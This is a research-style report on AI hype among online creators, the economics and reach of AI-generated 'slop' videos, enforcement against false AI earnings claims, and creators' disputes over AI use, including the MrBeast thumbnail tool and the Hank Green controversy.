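The closest test is a study of scientific papers, *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025). It is hard to tell whether a bold paper gets attention for its boldness or for its results, so the researchers devised a way to separate the two. They took 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an AI model write 30 new abstracts for each from the same methods and results, in styles from cautious to promotional. An AI judge then compared the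 real abstract with each of the 30 and gave it a high score if it made stronger claims than most of them. When people with computer science degrees made a sample of the same comparisons, their majority choice matched the judge's 88% of the time.

A one-point rise in this score, on a scale from about −5 to 5, was associated with about 24 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. A one-point rise in the reviewers' average rating was associated with about 89 more citations. But the score had almost no correlation with the reviewers' ratings. Reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper, while many other people, probably including those scrolling through a feed, see only the abstract. The analysis adjusted for reviewers' ratings, field and year, but not for the authors' fame or how hard they promoted their work, so boldness may not have caused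 all of the extra attention.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that writing with AI contributes to hype, separately from any incentive to get clicks. Abstracts became much bolder after 2023. In 2024 and 2025, an estimated 21% of the text in the boldest tenth was AI-written, compared with 9% in the most cautious tenth. Two-thirds of the AI writing styles produced stronger claims than the human-written abstracts did. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that sensational wording in abstracts at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, rose by about half between 2015 and 2024, and that the gap with other fields widened after 2022. Creators who draft social-media posts with AI may also sound more excited than they are.

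Epocrates' *Clinician-created health videos often lack solid evidence* (2026) summarises an analysis that compared health videos by the strength of their evidence instead of their wording. It covered 309 YouTube videos about cancer and diabetes made by medical professionals. Videos with the weakest evidence drew about 35% more views than those with the strongest. In the worked example, 35% more views would be worth $28 per post. Viewers may have preferred those videos for their topics or presenters, however.

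*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) reports a much larger effect, but the result depends on how Bose adjusted for followers. The study compared posts by ten prominent AI optimists, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai, with posts by ten people classed as voicing workers' concerns. The optimists' posts got 3.1 times as much engagement on average, and 2.7 times as much after the adjustment, which divided engagement by the logarithm of the follower count. The optimists had nine times as many followers, but the logarithm was only about 17% higher for them. Dividing by the follower count instead reverses the result, with the optimists getting about a third as much engagement per follower as the other group. The gap also did not appear on Reddit, and an optimistic post isn't necessarily exaggerated.

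### Courses on making money with AI

People who sell tutorials on making money with AI gain by exaggerating the income, and such tutorials were already common in 2023. In *A Preliminary Exploration of YouTubers' Use of Generative-AI in Content Creation*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed 68 how-to videos from that year and found that about a fifth dealt with marketing, including affiliate income, freelancing and ways to earn from AI-generated content.

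In one video, a YouTuber used ChatGPT and the video generator Pictory to make a product review that would earn commission from Amazon. The process doesn't require the reviewer to have used the product. A guide to making money from short AI-generated videos suggested asking ChatGPT for six lessons on self-discipline by Socrates. Lyu and colleagues searched specifically for how-to videos about AI, so their figure doesn't measure how much of YouTube consists of such advice. They also didn't check whether anyone who followed the advice made money.

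Some evidence suggests that the money has become harder to make. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that members mainly used language models and image generators for get-rich-quick schemes, low-level fraud and passive income, not for hacking. From 2024 onwards, many who ran websites for advertising revenue complained that their income was falling. They responded by using AI to publish more, hoping to make up for lower earnings per page.

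Members of cybercrime forums are an unusual sample, and people whose websites are thriving have less reason to complain. Still, the problem should affect any method that is easy to copy. As more people take a course and enter the same niche, each is likely to earn less, while the seller keeps the course fees.

### Enforcement against false earnings claims

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced Operation AI Comply, a set of cases that included several against companies promising to use AI to help people make money through online shops. One of them, Ecommerce Empire Builders, told consumers they could make millions of dollars. In May 2025 the company and its owner agreed to stop selling business opportunities and to hand over assets for refunds, according to the FTC.

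Air AI sold coaching, along with software that it said could replace human customer-service staff. According to the FTC's complaint, as reported by CFO Dive, the company claimed that customers "would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days" and took about $19 million from them. A settlement announced in March 2026 bans Air AI from marketing business opportunities, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The FTC says the proposed order also bans the company and its operators from making earnings claims without adequate evidence.

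However, enforcement is slow and rare. The FTC says Air AI had been making false claims for at least two and a half years before the agency sued in August 2025. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. An individual creator who exaggerates what students earn probably faces only a small legal risk.

A creator who says that AI will replace accountants faces less legal risk than a company that makes claims about its customers' earnings. The FTC can ask the company to prove what its customers earned, but a prediction is usually closer to opinion. According to the trade site Everything-PR, the largest judgments in recent AI cases concerned earnings promises rather than product accuracy.

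### What does being wrong cost a creator?

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the company behind the AI writing tool HyperWrite, published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic, and wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. The essay had 65 million views within about two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

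In September 2024, Shumer released an AI model, Reflection 70B, and claimed state-of-the-art results that independent researchers could not reproduce. The blog post *something big is being sold* recounts the episode and points out that Shumer also runs a fund that invests in AI. The failure may have lost him business that outsiders can't see, but it didn't stop him from reaching an enormous audience 17 months later.

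Critics responded to the essay quickly. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, called it "a masterpiece of hype" and objected that Shumer gave no data to support a central claim. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) called its tone and most of its conclusions irresponsible, but they agreed with Shumer that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed. Models have improved since then.

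Exaggeration is less risky in AI than in a slower field because enthusiasts are often right eventually. A creator who calls every release revolutionary will sometimes be correct, and followers who remember only the correct predictions can't easily tell that creator from a good forecaster. But dismissing every excited claim would also have been a mistake, because some of the changes were real.

Creators who depend on sponsors or loyal subscribers have a lot to lose from backlash, as the guests at OpenAI's retreat discovered, but those who earn money from views may not mind it. Garilao, an AI video maker whose channel had nearly 600,000 subscribers, told Ruwitch (2025) that accusations of producing slop used to bother him. Now he gives those comments a heart and thanks people for the engagement.

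Creators can also build an audience by attacking AI, which gives them a reason to correct hype and sometimes to exaggerate in the other direction. Ed Zitron, one of the best-known critics, has a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to an interview reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) reports that his podcast has reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows. His incentives are mixed, since he also runs a public relations firm that has worked for AI companies, according to *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron* (Craggs, 2026).

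In November 2024, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Luu checked this against Meta's accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron's audience was still growing in October 2025, after Meta had reported results inconsistent with his claim for most of a year.

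## Who makes AI slop, how does it pay and how far does it spread?

Anyone with a phone and a video generator can make AI slop. Journalists and researchers have documented producers ranging from a student working alone to accounts that upload dozens of videos a day. Platforms usually pay very little per view, so most of these producers keep their costs low and hope a few videos become extremely popular.

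### From idea to payment

In December 2024, the month OpenAI released Sora to the public, someone began posting AI videos on an Instagram account called FutureRiderUS. The videos showed a motorcycle riding through futuristic landscapes and usually got 20,000 to 30,000 views each. In January 2025, fake images of the Hollywood sign in flames spread online after wildfires broke out in Los Angeles. *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich*, by Thomas, traces what the account did next.

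The owner of FutureRiderUS began by copying an idea that was already popular, a burning Hollywood sign. The post got a million views, at least 30 times the account's usual number.

Making such a video takes very little work. The owner later sold a guide to the method, which is to find out what is trending, type it into Sora to get something similar, add music, post the result and repeat several times a day. According to the guide, 30 minutes is enough for one video. In the accompanying screen recording, the whole process takes seven minutes, from prompt to upload.

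Many video formats need a script. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers and the AI Tools* describes producers who had ChatGPT write lists of fun facts and could buy AI voiceover and editing tools to turn such text into videos.

A FutureRiderUS video of firefighters rescuing baby animals got 23 million views, so the account posted more like it. When views began to slow, it dropped the firefighters and showed animals running from the flames. One video showed a swan bleeding on a freeway, with no fire visible. Seven of the account's most popular posts, from a roughly 24-hour period starting on 10 January, got about 94 million views in total.

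Meta doesn't publish what it pays creators for views of short Instagram videos, but a few influencers told Thomas that they had recently earned about $100 to $120 per million views. At those rates, 94 million views would earn $9,400 to $11,280. The true figure could be quite different, because the rate depends on who is watching and Thomas could not see what Meta paid.

The owner also sold a guide. On 18 January, while the fires were still burning, FutureRiderUS advertised it as a $19.99 course that would teach people to earn $5,000 a month from viral videos. The owner would have to sell about 470 copies to match the lower estimate of the income from views. The owner told Thomas that the guide was selling well, but Thomas reports no sales figure.

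The method doesn't always work, even for the person selling it. On 14 January, as interest in the fires faded, FutureRiderUS posted an AI collage about the war in Gaza, where a ceasefire seemed close. The collage had fewer than 10,000 views after nearly a day, and a few hours later the account shared a post showing a bear eating honey.

### Who the producers are

Garilao, the video maker who thanks people for calling his work slop, is a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines. His YouTube videos show a cartoon kitten and its muscular father in misadventures such as getting stuck in a pool of slime. He makes one or two a day, using ChatGPT for the characters, Kling for the video and other software for editing. He earned $9,000 in May 2025, his best month so far, according to Ruwitch's NPR report, *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. That is more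 than a year's pay in the kind of entry-level job he expects after university.

Each clip takes Garilao one or two hours, so he probably worked between 31 and 124 hours that month and earned roughly $73 to $290 an hour. He attributes part of the success to adding characters from "Italian brainrot", an already popular set of AI-generated memes that includes a shark in Nike trainers. He reported the income himself, and his best month is a poor guide to what he usually earns. He spends more time on each video than the FutureRiderUS guide recommends and considers the work creative, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is slop.

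Other producers cover whatever is in the news. In 2025 the rapper and music executive Sean "Diddy" Combs stood trial in New York, and Indicator found 26 YouTube channels exploiting the case with a mix of AI-generated material and false claims. Their roughly 900 videos on Combs drew nearly 70 million views over 12 months.

One of these channels, Pak Gov Update, started with amateurish videos about public pensions in Pakistan, the most popular of which got 18,000 views. It then switched to videos about Combs. One of them ran for nearly half an hour, with AI-generated narration over clips from television news. Its thumbnail showed Jay-Z crying beside the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which he never said. The video had 113,000 views within about two weeks of the switch.

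Indicator does not say what the channels earned. Long YouTube videos pay much better than short ones, and *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) cites a 2021 report of about $2,000 in advertising revenue per million views. If YouTube paid all 26 channels at that rate, they would have made around $140,000 in total, an average of $5,400 each. Estimates for the biggest slop channels, such as the video-editing company Kapwing's, also depend on assumed rates.

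The most automated producers are what AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, calls Agentic AI Accounts. They use AI to produce posts in bulk and quickly find out what attracts viewers. The term also covers partly automated accounts, so a person may still choose the topics and operate the tools. For *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) monitored 354 of them on TikTok from 13 August to 13 September 2025 and collected 43,798 posts in more than 20 languages. Some accounts averaged 11 posts a day, and one posted 70 times in a single day. Almost two-thirds of the accounts had existed only since early 2025.

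The accounts together had more than 4.5 billion views, but most probably earned little or nothing directly from TikTok. Only 129 had enough followers for its Creator Rewards Program, and 13% of those accounts' posts met the other requirements for payment. One likely reason is that the programme pays only for videos longer than a minute.

Some of the accounts looked for money elsewhere, by promoting health supplements, AI tools and courses, by selling merchandise with AI-made designs, or by using a recurring AI character to attract sponsors as a human influencer would. Some of the accounts with AI-generated doctors that Indicator found in January 2026 were also selling health products and e-books, according to Science Feedback (2026).

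A small group of unpaid enthusiasts can also supply most of the AI-generated content on a subject. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of posts on X about the 2024 US election, found that 10% of the users who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80% of those images. Some of them presumably wanted to help a candidate or amuse their friends.

Other people earn money by supplying the producers and, like course sellers, get paid even if their customers' videos fail. 404 Media found people selling templates, stock clips, ready-made TikTok accounts, help with withdrawing earnings, and the services of low-wage video editors in poorer countries. Others used the messaging app Telegram to sell guides to making AI images for Facebook, according to 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*. Websites such as Yapper.so offer a catalogue of formats designed to go viral and suggest prompts for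 making them.

### Why low pay favours volume

Reported pay per thousand views varies widely. *YouTube Shorts Monetization in 2026* (Rentz, 2026) gives $0.01 to $0.06 for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube Shorts RPM & Growth Strategy in 2026* gives $0.328 for views in the United States and $0.166 for the United Kingdom, based on the creators the company works with. Both sets of figures come from companies that sell services to YouTubers. For TikTok's older Creator Fund, PPC Land's *Platform payments fuel AI slop flood across social media* reports $0.02 to $0.04.

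The table shows how many views a video needs at each rate to recover its cost. The two production costs, $1 and $200, are hypothetical.

| Source of payment | Pay per 1,000 views | Views to recover $1 | Views to recover $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok Creator Fund (PPC Land) | $0.02–$0.04 | 25,000–50,000 | 5–10 million |
| YouTube Shorts (Rentz) | $0.01–$0.06 | 17,000–100,000 | 3.3–20 million |
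| Instagram short videos (Thomas) | $0.10–$0.12 | 8,300–10,000 | 1.7–2 million |
| YouTube Shorts, US views (AIR Media-Tech) | $0.328 | 3,000 | 610,000 |
| YouTube advertising share, 2021 | about $2 | 500 | 100,000 |

At $0.05 per thousand views, near the top of Rentz's range, a video that costs $1 to make breaks even at 20,000 views, and one that costs $200 breaks even at 4 million. If a producer makes a hundred $1 videos and one of them reaches 5 million views, that video earns $250. This covers the $100 spent on all of them and leaves a $150 profit, even if nobody watches the other 99.

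Producers can't know in advance which video will succeed, so they have to weigh each video's cost against its chance of becoming a hit. If a hit earns $250 and every other video earns nothing, a $1 video is worth making as long as its chance of becoming a hit is above 0.4%. A $200 video needs a chance above 80%, which is 200 times as high, and few creators can be that confident about anything they post.

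Posting many videos also makes the income steadier. If each cheap video had an independent 1% chance of becoming a hit, a batch of a hundred would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a platform can remove the whole account and viewers may tire of the format after the first ten videos.

The sum also leaves out the producer's time. Suppose each video takes half an hour, as the FutureRiderUS guide suggests, and the producer could otherwise earn $10 an hour. Each video then costs $6, and a hundred cost $600, far more than the $250 from one hit. For someone who could otherwise earn $2 an hour, a hundred videos cost $200, so one hit still leaves a profit of $50. This helps explain why so many producers live in low-wage countries and why the others have a strong reason to automate.

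Platforms' entry requirements make it even harder for beginners to earn money. Rentz says that a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and 10 million Shorts views within 90 days to earn advertising money from Shorts. A new channel whose only success is a video with 5 million views would therefore get nothing. At $0.05 per thousand views, a channel would miss out on $500 from the 10 million views it needs to qualify.

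Higher rates per view give creators less reason to mass-produce videos. At $2 per thousand views, a video that costs $200 to make breaks even at 100,000 views, which a creator with a loyal audience might get every time. Makers of long videos therefore have more reason to invest in each one, although the Combs channels show that cheap long videos can also be profitable.

### What platforms gain and lose

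Platforms sell advertisements, so they benefit from anything that keeps people watching. Producers of slop take most of the risk, because platforms pay them only for videos that people watch. Platforms also encourage frequent posting. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, point out that TikTok advises creators to keep sharing fresh content that "doesn't require a big production budget". They found hundreds of AI videos of pets doing the same motorbike dance, all from one template, and some accounts posted dozens of videos like this every day. Li and Banks add that the large platforms are building their own AI creation tools while paying for slop through their monetisation programmes.

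The platform pays to store, distribute and moderate every upload, including those that nobody watches. According to *After One-Click Video* (2026), the difficulty of making videos used to initially filter uploads by keeping most people out. Now the recommender system has to do more of the filtering by showing new videos to small groups of users and seeing how they react, which wastes some viewers' time when the videos are bad.

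Slop can also reduce what other creators earn. In 2020 TikTok set up a $200 million fund for US creators and divided it according to their share of views. *After One-Click Video* reports that as more creators joined, one well-known creator's pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views. This happened before AI video generators were widely available, but a large influx of AI videos would lower the rate paid by any fixed fund in the same way. Halving the rate doubles the number of views a video needs to break even. An artist who spends a week on each video may then give up, while someone whose clips cost $1 each to make can compensate by making more.

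If good creators leave or viewers get fed up, the platform eventually loses advertising too. Koebler, the 404 Media journalist who investigated Facebook's AI images, told NPR that mass-produced slop was crushing artists and photographers by taking attention away from them, though he offered no measurement.

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026, and by June the company had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company stopped paying for such music in December. Yet in August creators had warned that a change in how YouTube counts views would bring more slop, according to *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026).

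### What AI Forensics found in search results

AI-generated content may not spread further than human-made content, even if producers have incentives to make it. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues compared the two in TikTok and Instagram search results in June 2025. They searched for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland, covering Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the pope, history and health, and examined the top 30 results for each search. They used search results rather than personalised feeds because a feed depends heavily on what its user has watched before.

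Two people independently judged whether each post contained AI-generated images or video, without seeing the labels or hashtags that might have influenced them. They disagreed on about 10% of posts in the first batch and about 4% of later posts, and settled each disagreement by discussion.

About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery. The share on Instagram was much smaller, at 4.9% in the audit's text but 2% to 3% in a table. On TikTok, history searches had the highest share, at around 40% in Germany, while health searches never exceeded 17% in any country. These figures count a video each time it appeared in a search, and about 31% of the TikTok results were duplicates.

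After removing the duplicates, the researchers had 140 AI videos from TikTok, and 121 of them came from Agentic AI Accounts. For this audit, an account qualified if its ten most recent posts consisted entirely of AI-generated imagery. Somebody making every video by hand with Sora would meet that test, so the 86% figure is good evidence of specialisation and weaker evidence of automation. The researchers divided the accounts into three types:

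- Mono-topic accounts repeat one idea with small changes, such as Trump as a toddler.
- Poly-topic accounts try many ideas, from cartoon animals to public figures, and usually follow trends.
- Hybrid accounts mix AI images with stock or found footage, under an AI-generated story and voice. They often tell shocking tales of crime or mysteries.

On Instagram, only two of the 13 AI posts came from Agentic AI Accounts, and eight came from accounts that regularly mixed AI with ordinary content. We can't conclude much about Instagram from 13 posts.

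Four of the 30 most-viewed TikTok videos in the first round of searches (13%) were AI slop. That is about half of AI-generated content's share of the results overall, so there is no sign that slop was more likely than other videos to be among the 30 most viewed. The comparison is rough because not all AI-generated content is slop, and the AI videos were newer on average, so they had less time to collect views.

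TikTok users sent AI videos to other people about 1.15 times as often as other videos. The figure isn't adjusted for topic or account size, either of which could explain the 15% difference. The researchers found no strong link between AI imagery and a video's position in search results.

### AI-generated misinformation on X

Stronger evidence that AI-generated content spreads further comes from X, but it covers only misleading posts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025. All carried a Community Note, a correction that X users write and X displays if people with differing views rate it helpful. The researchers used an AI model to identify the 6,024 posts whose notes mentioned AI-generated content.

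AI-generated misinformation did better on average than other misinformation. Part of the gap came from differences in the posts and the accounts posting them, so the researchers adjusted for each post's topic, sentiment, believability, harmfulness, media type and month, and for each account's age, verification, followers and number of accounts followed.

| Compared with other misinformation | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
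| --- | --- | --- |
| Impressions (times X showed the post) | +40% | +12% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |

The adjustment removes most of the gap in impressions and likes. AI posts were more likely, for instance, to contain an image or a video and to be about entertainment. They also came from accounts with fewer followers on average (about 596,000, compared with 882,000), which would normally mean fewer impressions and likes.

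The adjusted figures compare AI-generated misinformation with similar misinformation from similar accounts. They leave out one possible effect of AI: people who can't film or draw can use it to add a picture to a false claim, which may help the claim spread. The unadjusted figures include this effect, so which column to use depends on whether it should count. Neither column proves that AI caused the difference, because the study only observed what people posted.

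X users also decide which posts get notes. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that misleading AI videos got their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real footage with a false caption. If people are slower to notice AI videos, the ones they flag may be unusually popular, which would exaggerate the gap in popularity. However, users rated 81% of notes on AI videos as helpful, compared with 71% for the false captions. That could bring a larger number of obscure AI videos into a sample like Drolsbach and colleagues', so the overall direction of bias is unclear.

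Chrysidis and colleagues measured virality differently, using more than 150,000 posts with notes dating up to January 2026. They called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month, and compared each category's share of viral posts with its share of all posts. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all posts, AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common, and real pictures with false captions were 0.91 times as common. The AI posts mostly drew likes, while the false captions drew more discussion.

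These results don't show how ordinary AI-generated content compares with ordinary human-made content. Nobody would write a note correcting Garilao's kitten or a real kitten video, because neither makes a factual claim. AI might help a false story by supplying a dramatic picture of something that never happened, but do nothing for a cooking video.

Results from Reddit suggest that the distinction between AI images and misinformation matters. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) studied 5,660 posts from five communities, four about politics, propaganda or conspiracy theories and one about deepfakes. Posts with AI images but no misinformation had an average score, based on users' votes, of 1,809. Posts with misinformation but no AI images averaged 35,567, and posts with both averaged 22,991.

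Posts that combined AI images with misinformation spread furthest through reposting. Their chains of related posts averaged about 27 posts, compared with five for AI images alone and fewer than three for misinformation alone. However, software sorted the posts, and its misinformation labels matched a human reviewer's only about 80% of the time. The averages also mix communities of different sizes, so a low average for AI images may be partly because people posted them in smaller communities.

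### Ordinary AI-generated posts

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of ordinary posts, though it is now quite old. It compared 16,600 articles on the blogging platform Medium, half of which a detector had classified as AI-generated and half as human-written. The AI articles averaged 69 likes and 4.2 comments, while the human ones averaged 128 likes and 7.4 comments.

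Less popular authors used AI more, which could have explained why AI articles got fewer likes, but the gap remained among authors with similar numbers of followers. Among those with more than 5,000, for example, AI articles averaged 127 likes and human ones 212. Readers may have disliked the AI writing, or people who use AI to write may also put less effort into choosing a subject. The finding may not hold for newer articles, because the data end in October 2024 and language models write much better now. It also may not apply to ten-second videos, which have little in common with Medium articles.

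*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that gave people AI tools to use in social media discussions. The tools increased engagement and the amount people wrote, but lowered the perceived quality of the discussion. The result applies to AI-assisted content, not to posts that AI produced on its own. At least one of the tools also had instructions to encourage people to like and comment, so some of the extra engagement is to be expected.

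*The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (2026) examines AI-made videos about footballers and finds that their view counts varied widely. Videos featuring Lionel Messi had the most total views, partly because there were so many of them, but the much less famous Vozinha and Rayan Cherki ranked among the highest for average views per video. Videos mentioning Fish Audio, an AI voice tool, had the highest average of any tool, though there were only eight. The study has no human-made videos for comparison, but its results suggest that "AI-generated" is too broad a category to predict how well a post will do.

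### Viral hits and typical posts

Most of the famous examples of slop went viral, and journalists rarely write about videos that few people watch, so these examples are a poor guide to how the typical AI-generated post performs. AI Forensics found the 354 TikTok accounts it studied by scrolling the For You feed, where TikTok recommends videos, so it could not have included accounts that TikTok never recommended.

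Averages can mislead in the same way. If one of the producer's hundred $1 videos gets 5 million views and the other 99 get 500 each, the average is about 50,000 views, well above the 20,000 needed to break even, but the typical video earns two and a half cents. The AI Forensics accounts averaged about 103,000 views per post, if their 4.5 billion views all came from the 43,798 posts collected, but a few posts could likewise account for most of those views.

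Views of human-made videos are also very unevenly distributed. *After One-Click Video* cites a 2018 study in which the top 3% of YouTube channels got more than 85% of views. A fair test would compare both the median views and the biggest hits in random samples of AI-generated and human-made posts of the same age, on the same topics and from accounts of similar size. No study described here does all of that.

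Nearly all AI-generated posts fail to go viral, even where they are more likely to do so than other posts. Chrysidis and colleagues defined virality so that 1% of all misleading image posts in their data qualified. AI-generated images were over-represented among the viral posts by a factor of 1.56, so about 1.6% of them went viral.

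## Do creators avoid criticising each other's AI output, and why?

No published study appears to measure how often creators spot a peer's AI slop and decide to say nothing. They plausibly do hold back, but much of the evidence for this comes from students, office workers and other people who don't post for a living. Creators have also publicly attacked each other over AI, sometimes fiercely.

It is hard to show that creators deliberately avoid criticising each other's AI output, because most creators never comment on most other creators' work, whatever its faults. A researcher would have to find creators who had seen a peer's post, suspected that it was made with AI and thought it was bad. The researcher could then compare how often they spoke up with how often creators speak up about plagiarism or factual errors.

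The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Chris Hall, who interviewed makers of factual YouTube videos for his PhD. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), he writes that they share norms on accuracy, sources and sponsorship, and that they "hold each other to account". His example is Johnny Harris, who left the news site Vox to become a full-time YouTuber. Four other YouTubers published videos fact-checking Harris, and he started linking to his sources. So some creators do criticise peers by name, at least over errors they can document. But Hall's interviewees have standards much like those of journalists, and people who make comedy sketches or kitten videos may not.

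*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* lists other subjects creators have complained about publicly, including copyright abuse, censorship and predatory behaviour. Some of these complaints are about platforms, which are less awkward to criticise than colleagues.

### The attack on MrBeast's thumbnail tool

On 20 June 2025, Jimmy Donaldson (MrBeast), YouTube's most-subscribed creator, announced an AI tool for making thumbnails, the still images viewers see before clicking on a video. Tubefilter (2025) reported that the tool was part of ViewStats, an analytics service he had launched with a collaborator in 2023. Customers could recreate the style of existing thumbnails for $80 a month, according to Net Influencer's *MrBeast Removes AI Thumbnail Tool Following Creator Backlash*.

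The gaming YouTuber Jacksepticeye noticed that the promotion used his logo. "I hate what this platform is turning into. Fuck AI," he wrote, as quoted in PC Gamer's *MrBeast scraps AI YouTube thumbnail generator days after announcing it*. The streamer PointCrow alleged that the model was "clearly trained on all our thumbnails". He said he and his artists sometimes spent months on a thumbnail and that he would join any class action, according to Know Your Meme.

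Donaldson answered PointCrow the next day. He promised to let customers swap faces only on their own thumbnails, and said he wanted to help newcomers compete with people like him, who have 300 employees. Fast Company (2025) reported that the anger kept growing, and by 27 June he had replaced the tool with a directory of human artists. In a video quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that upsetting people in the YouTube community made him deeply sad.

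Creators challenged the most popular person in their business and won within a week, but they were defending their own work against a product they believed copied it. A creator who notices that a friend's narration sounds like ChatGPT has much less to gain from saying so.

### The Hank Green case

Hank Green, who has about 32 million subscribers across YouTube channels that include the educational series SciShow and Crash Course, has often criticised AI companies. When OpenAI released an app for sharing Sora videos in 2025, he called it "SlopTok" and said that anyone who scrolled it for fun should rethink how they use media, according to Tubefilter's *MrBeast is anxious about Sora taking his watch time*. In Digiday's *Why YouTube and TikTok creators aren’t going all-in on AI-generated videos*, he described his own AI policy, under which any words from ChatGPT in a script would count as a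 failure.

The trouble began on 22 July 2026 with a Hank Green video about stars, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy*. The video included an AI-generated graphic with incorrect maths about how a sphere's volume grows with its radius. Green apologised, said he had found the image online while in a rush, and removed that part of the video.

A week later, Green released a video about language with a guest called SoupyTime. In a cutaway to "future Hank", he said, "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback," then explained that words are human inventions. Pearl (2026) points out in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* that chatbots often say they appreciate the pushback when a user corrects them. Many viewers concluded that Green had read out an AI-generated script, including a remark that the chatbot had addressed to him.

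Green replied on X that he had improvised the line and was talking to SoupyTime. But he conceded that the video had an "AI feel" and wrote, "I was relying too much on generated notes," according to *Hank Green’s problem is not with AI* (Lindsay, 2026). He later deleted the post.

He then wrote a longer explanation on Reddit. He still denied that AI had written the script, but said he had relied on it too heavily to find research papers, which had kept him from finding his own way into a subject. He was "mortified" to have let people down (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m mortified’*). He also said he got dopamine from doing more and more with chatbots, which neither his wife nor his brother John considered healthy. He paused his personal channel and two online puzzle games.

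Finally, Green published a new AI policy with five rules:

- AI will not write, edit or outline any part of a script.
- The thesis of a video will always come from a person.
- Videos will contain no AI-generated images or music, and he will try to remove any that slip in.
- He will never trust AI output as a source.
- Educational videos will link to primary sources.

These rules seem to leave him free to search for papers with AI, as long as he relies on the papers themselves.

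Nobody has shown where the four suspicious words came from. Hall states as fact that Green left AI phrasing in a script, while Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* states as fact that a chatbot did not write the line. Both claims go beyond the public evidence, which consists of little more than the video and Green's own account. Green may also have improvised the line after picking up the phrase from ChatGPT. Daphne Ippolito, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely on AI for writing start to talk like it. Viewers were right that AI had played a part in the video, but they may have been wrong that it wrote some of the script.

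Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that the case set off a dispute among creators about when to use AI and how to disclose it. Adam Ragusea, who has over 2.5 million YouTube subscribers, called it an opportunity to examine the editorial standards of fact-based online media. When *Scientific American* asked other science communicators which uses of AI they found acceptable, they described their own habits. Raven Baxter uses AI for coding and for understanding her audience, but prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her field. Joe Hanson, who hosts *Be Smart* on PBS, has used AI to get through complex topics and doesn't think one rule would suit everyone.

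These remarks are milder than Jacksepticeye's. John Green, who makes videos with his brother Hank, was apparently blunter in private. Hank said John did not soften his criticism.

### Possible reasons for staying quiet

Creators depend on each other for guest appearances, recommendations and introductions to sponsors. Some also join engagement groups, whose members agree to like each other's posts. A creator who describes a collaborator's video as slop could lose all of this.

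The best available support for the idea that creators avoid this criticism because they depend on each other comes from another setting. *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) studied 20 writers and visual designers in South Korea's games industry and reported concerns that AI would increase reputational risks and change relationships between colleagues. This is some reason to think AI use is a sensitive subject among people who work together, but the study was about using AI, not criticising others for it. A better test would compare creators who have worked together, or who belong to the same engagement group, with creators who have no such ties. If those with ties criticised each other's AI use as often as those without, dependence would be a poor explanation.

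A critic who uses AI also risks looking like a hypocrite. *The creator economy’s stance on AI is shifting — again* (Mercante, 2026) reports a November 2025 poll by the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy, in which 87% of creators had increased their use of AI to make content over the previous year. When Donaldson worried publicly about Sora, many people brought up his thumbnail tool in reply.

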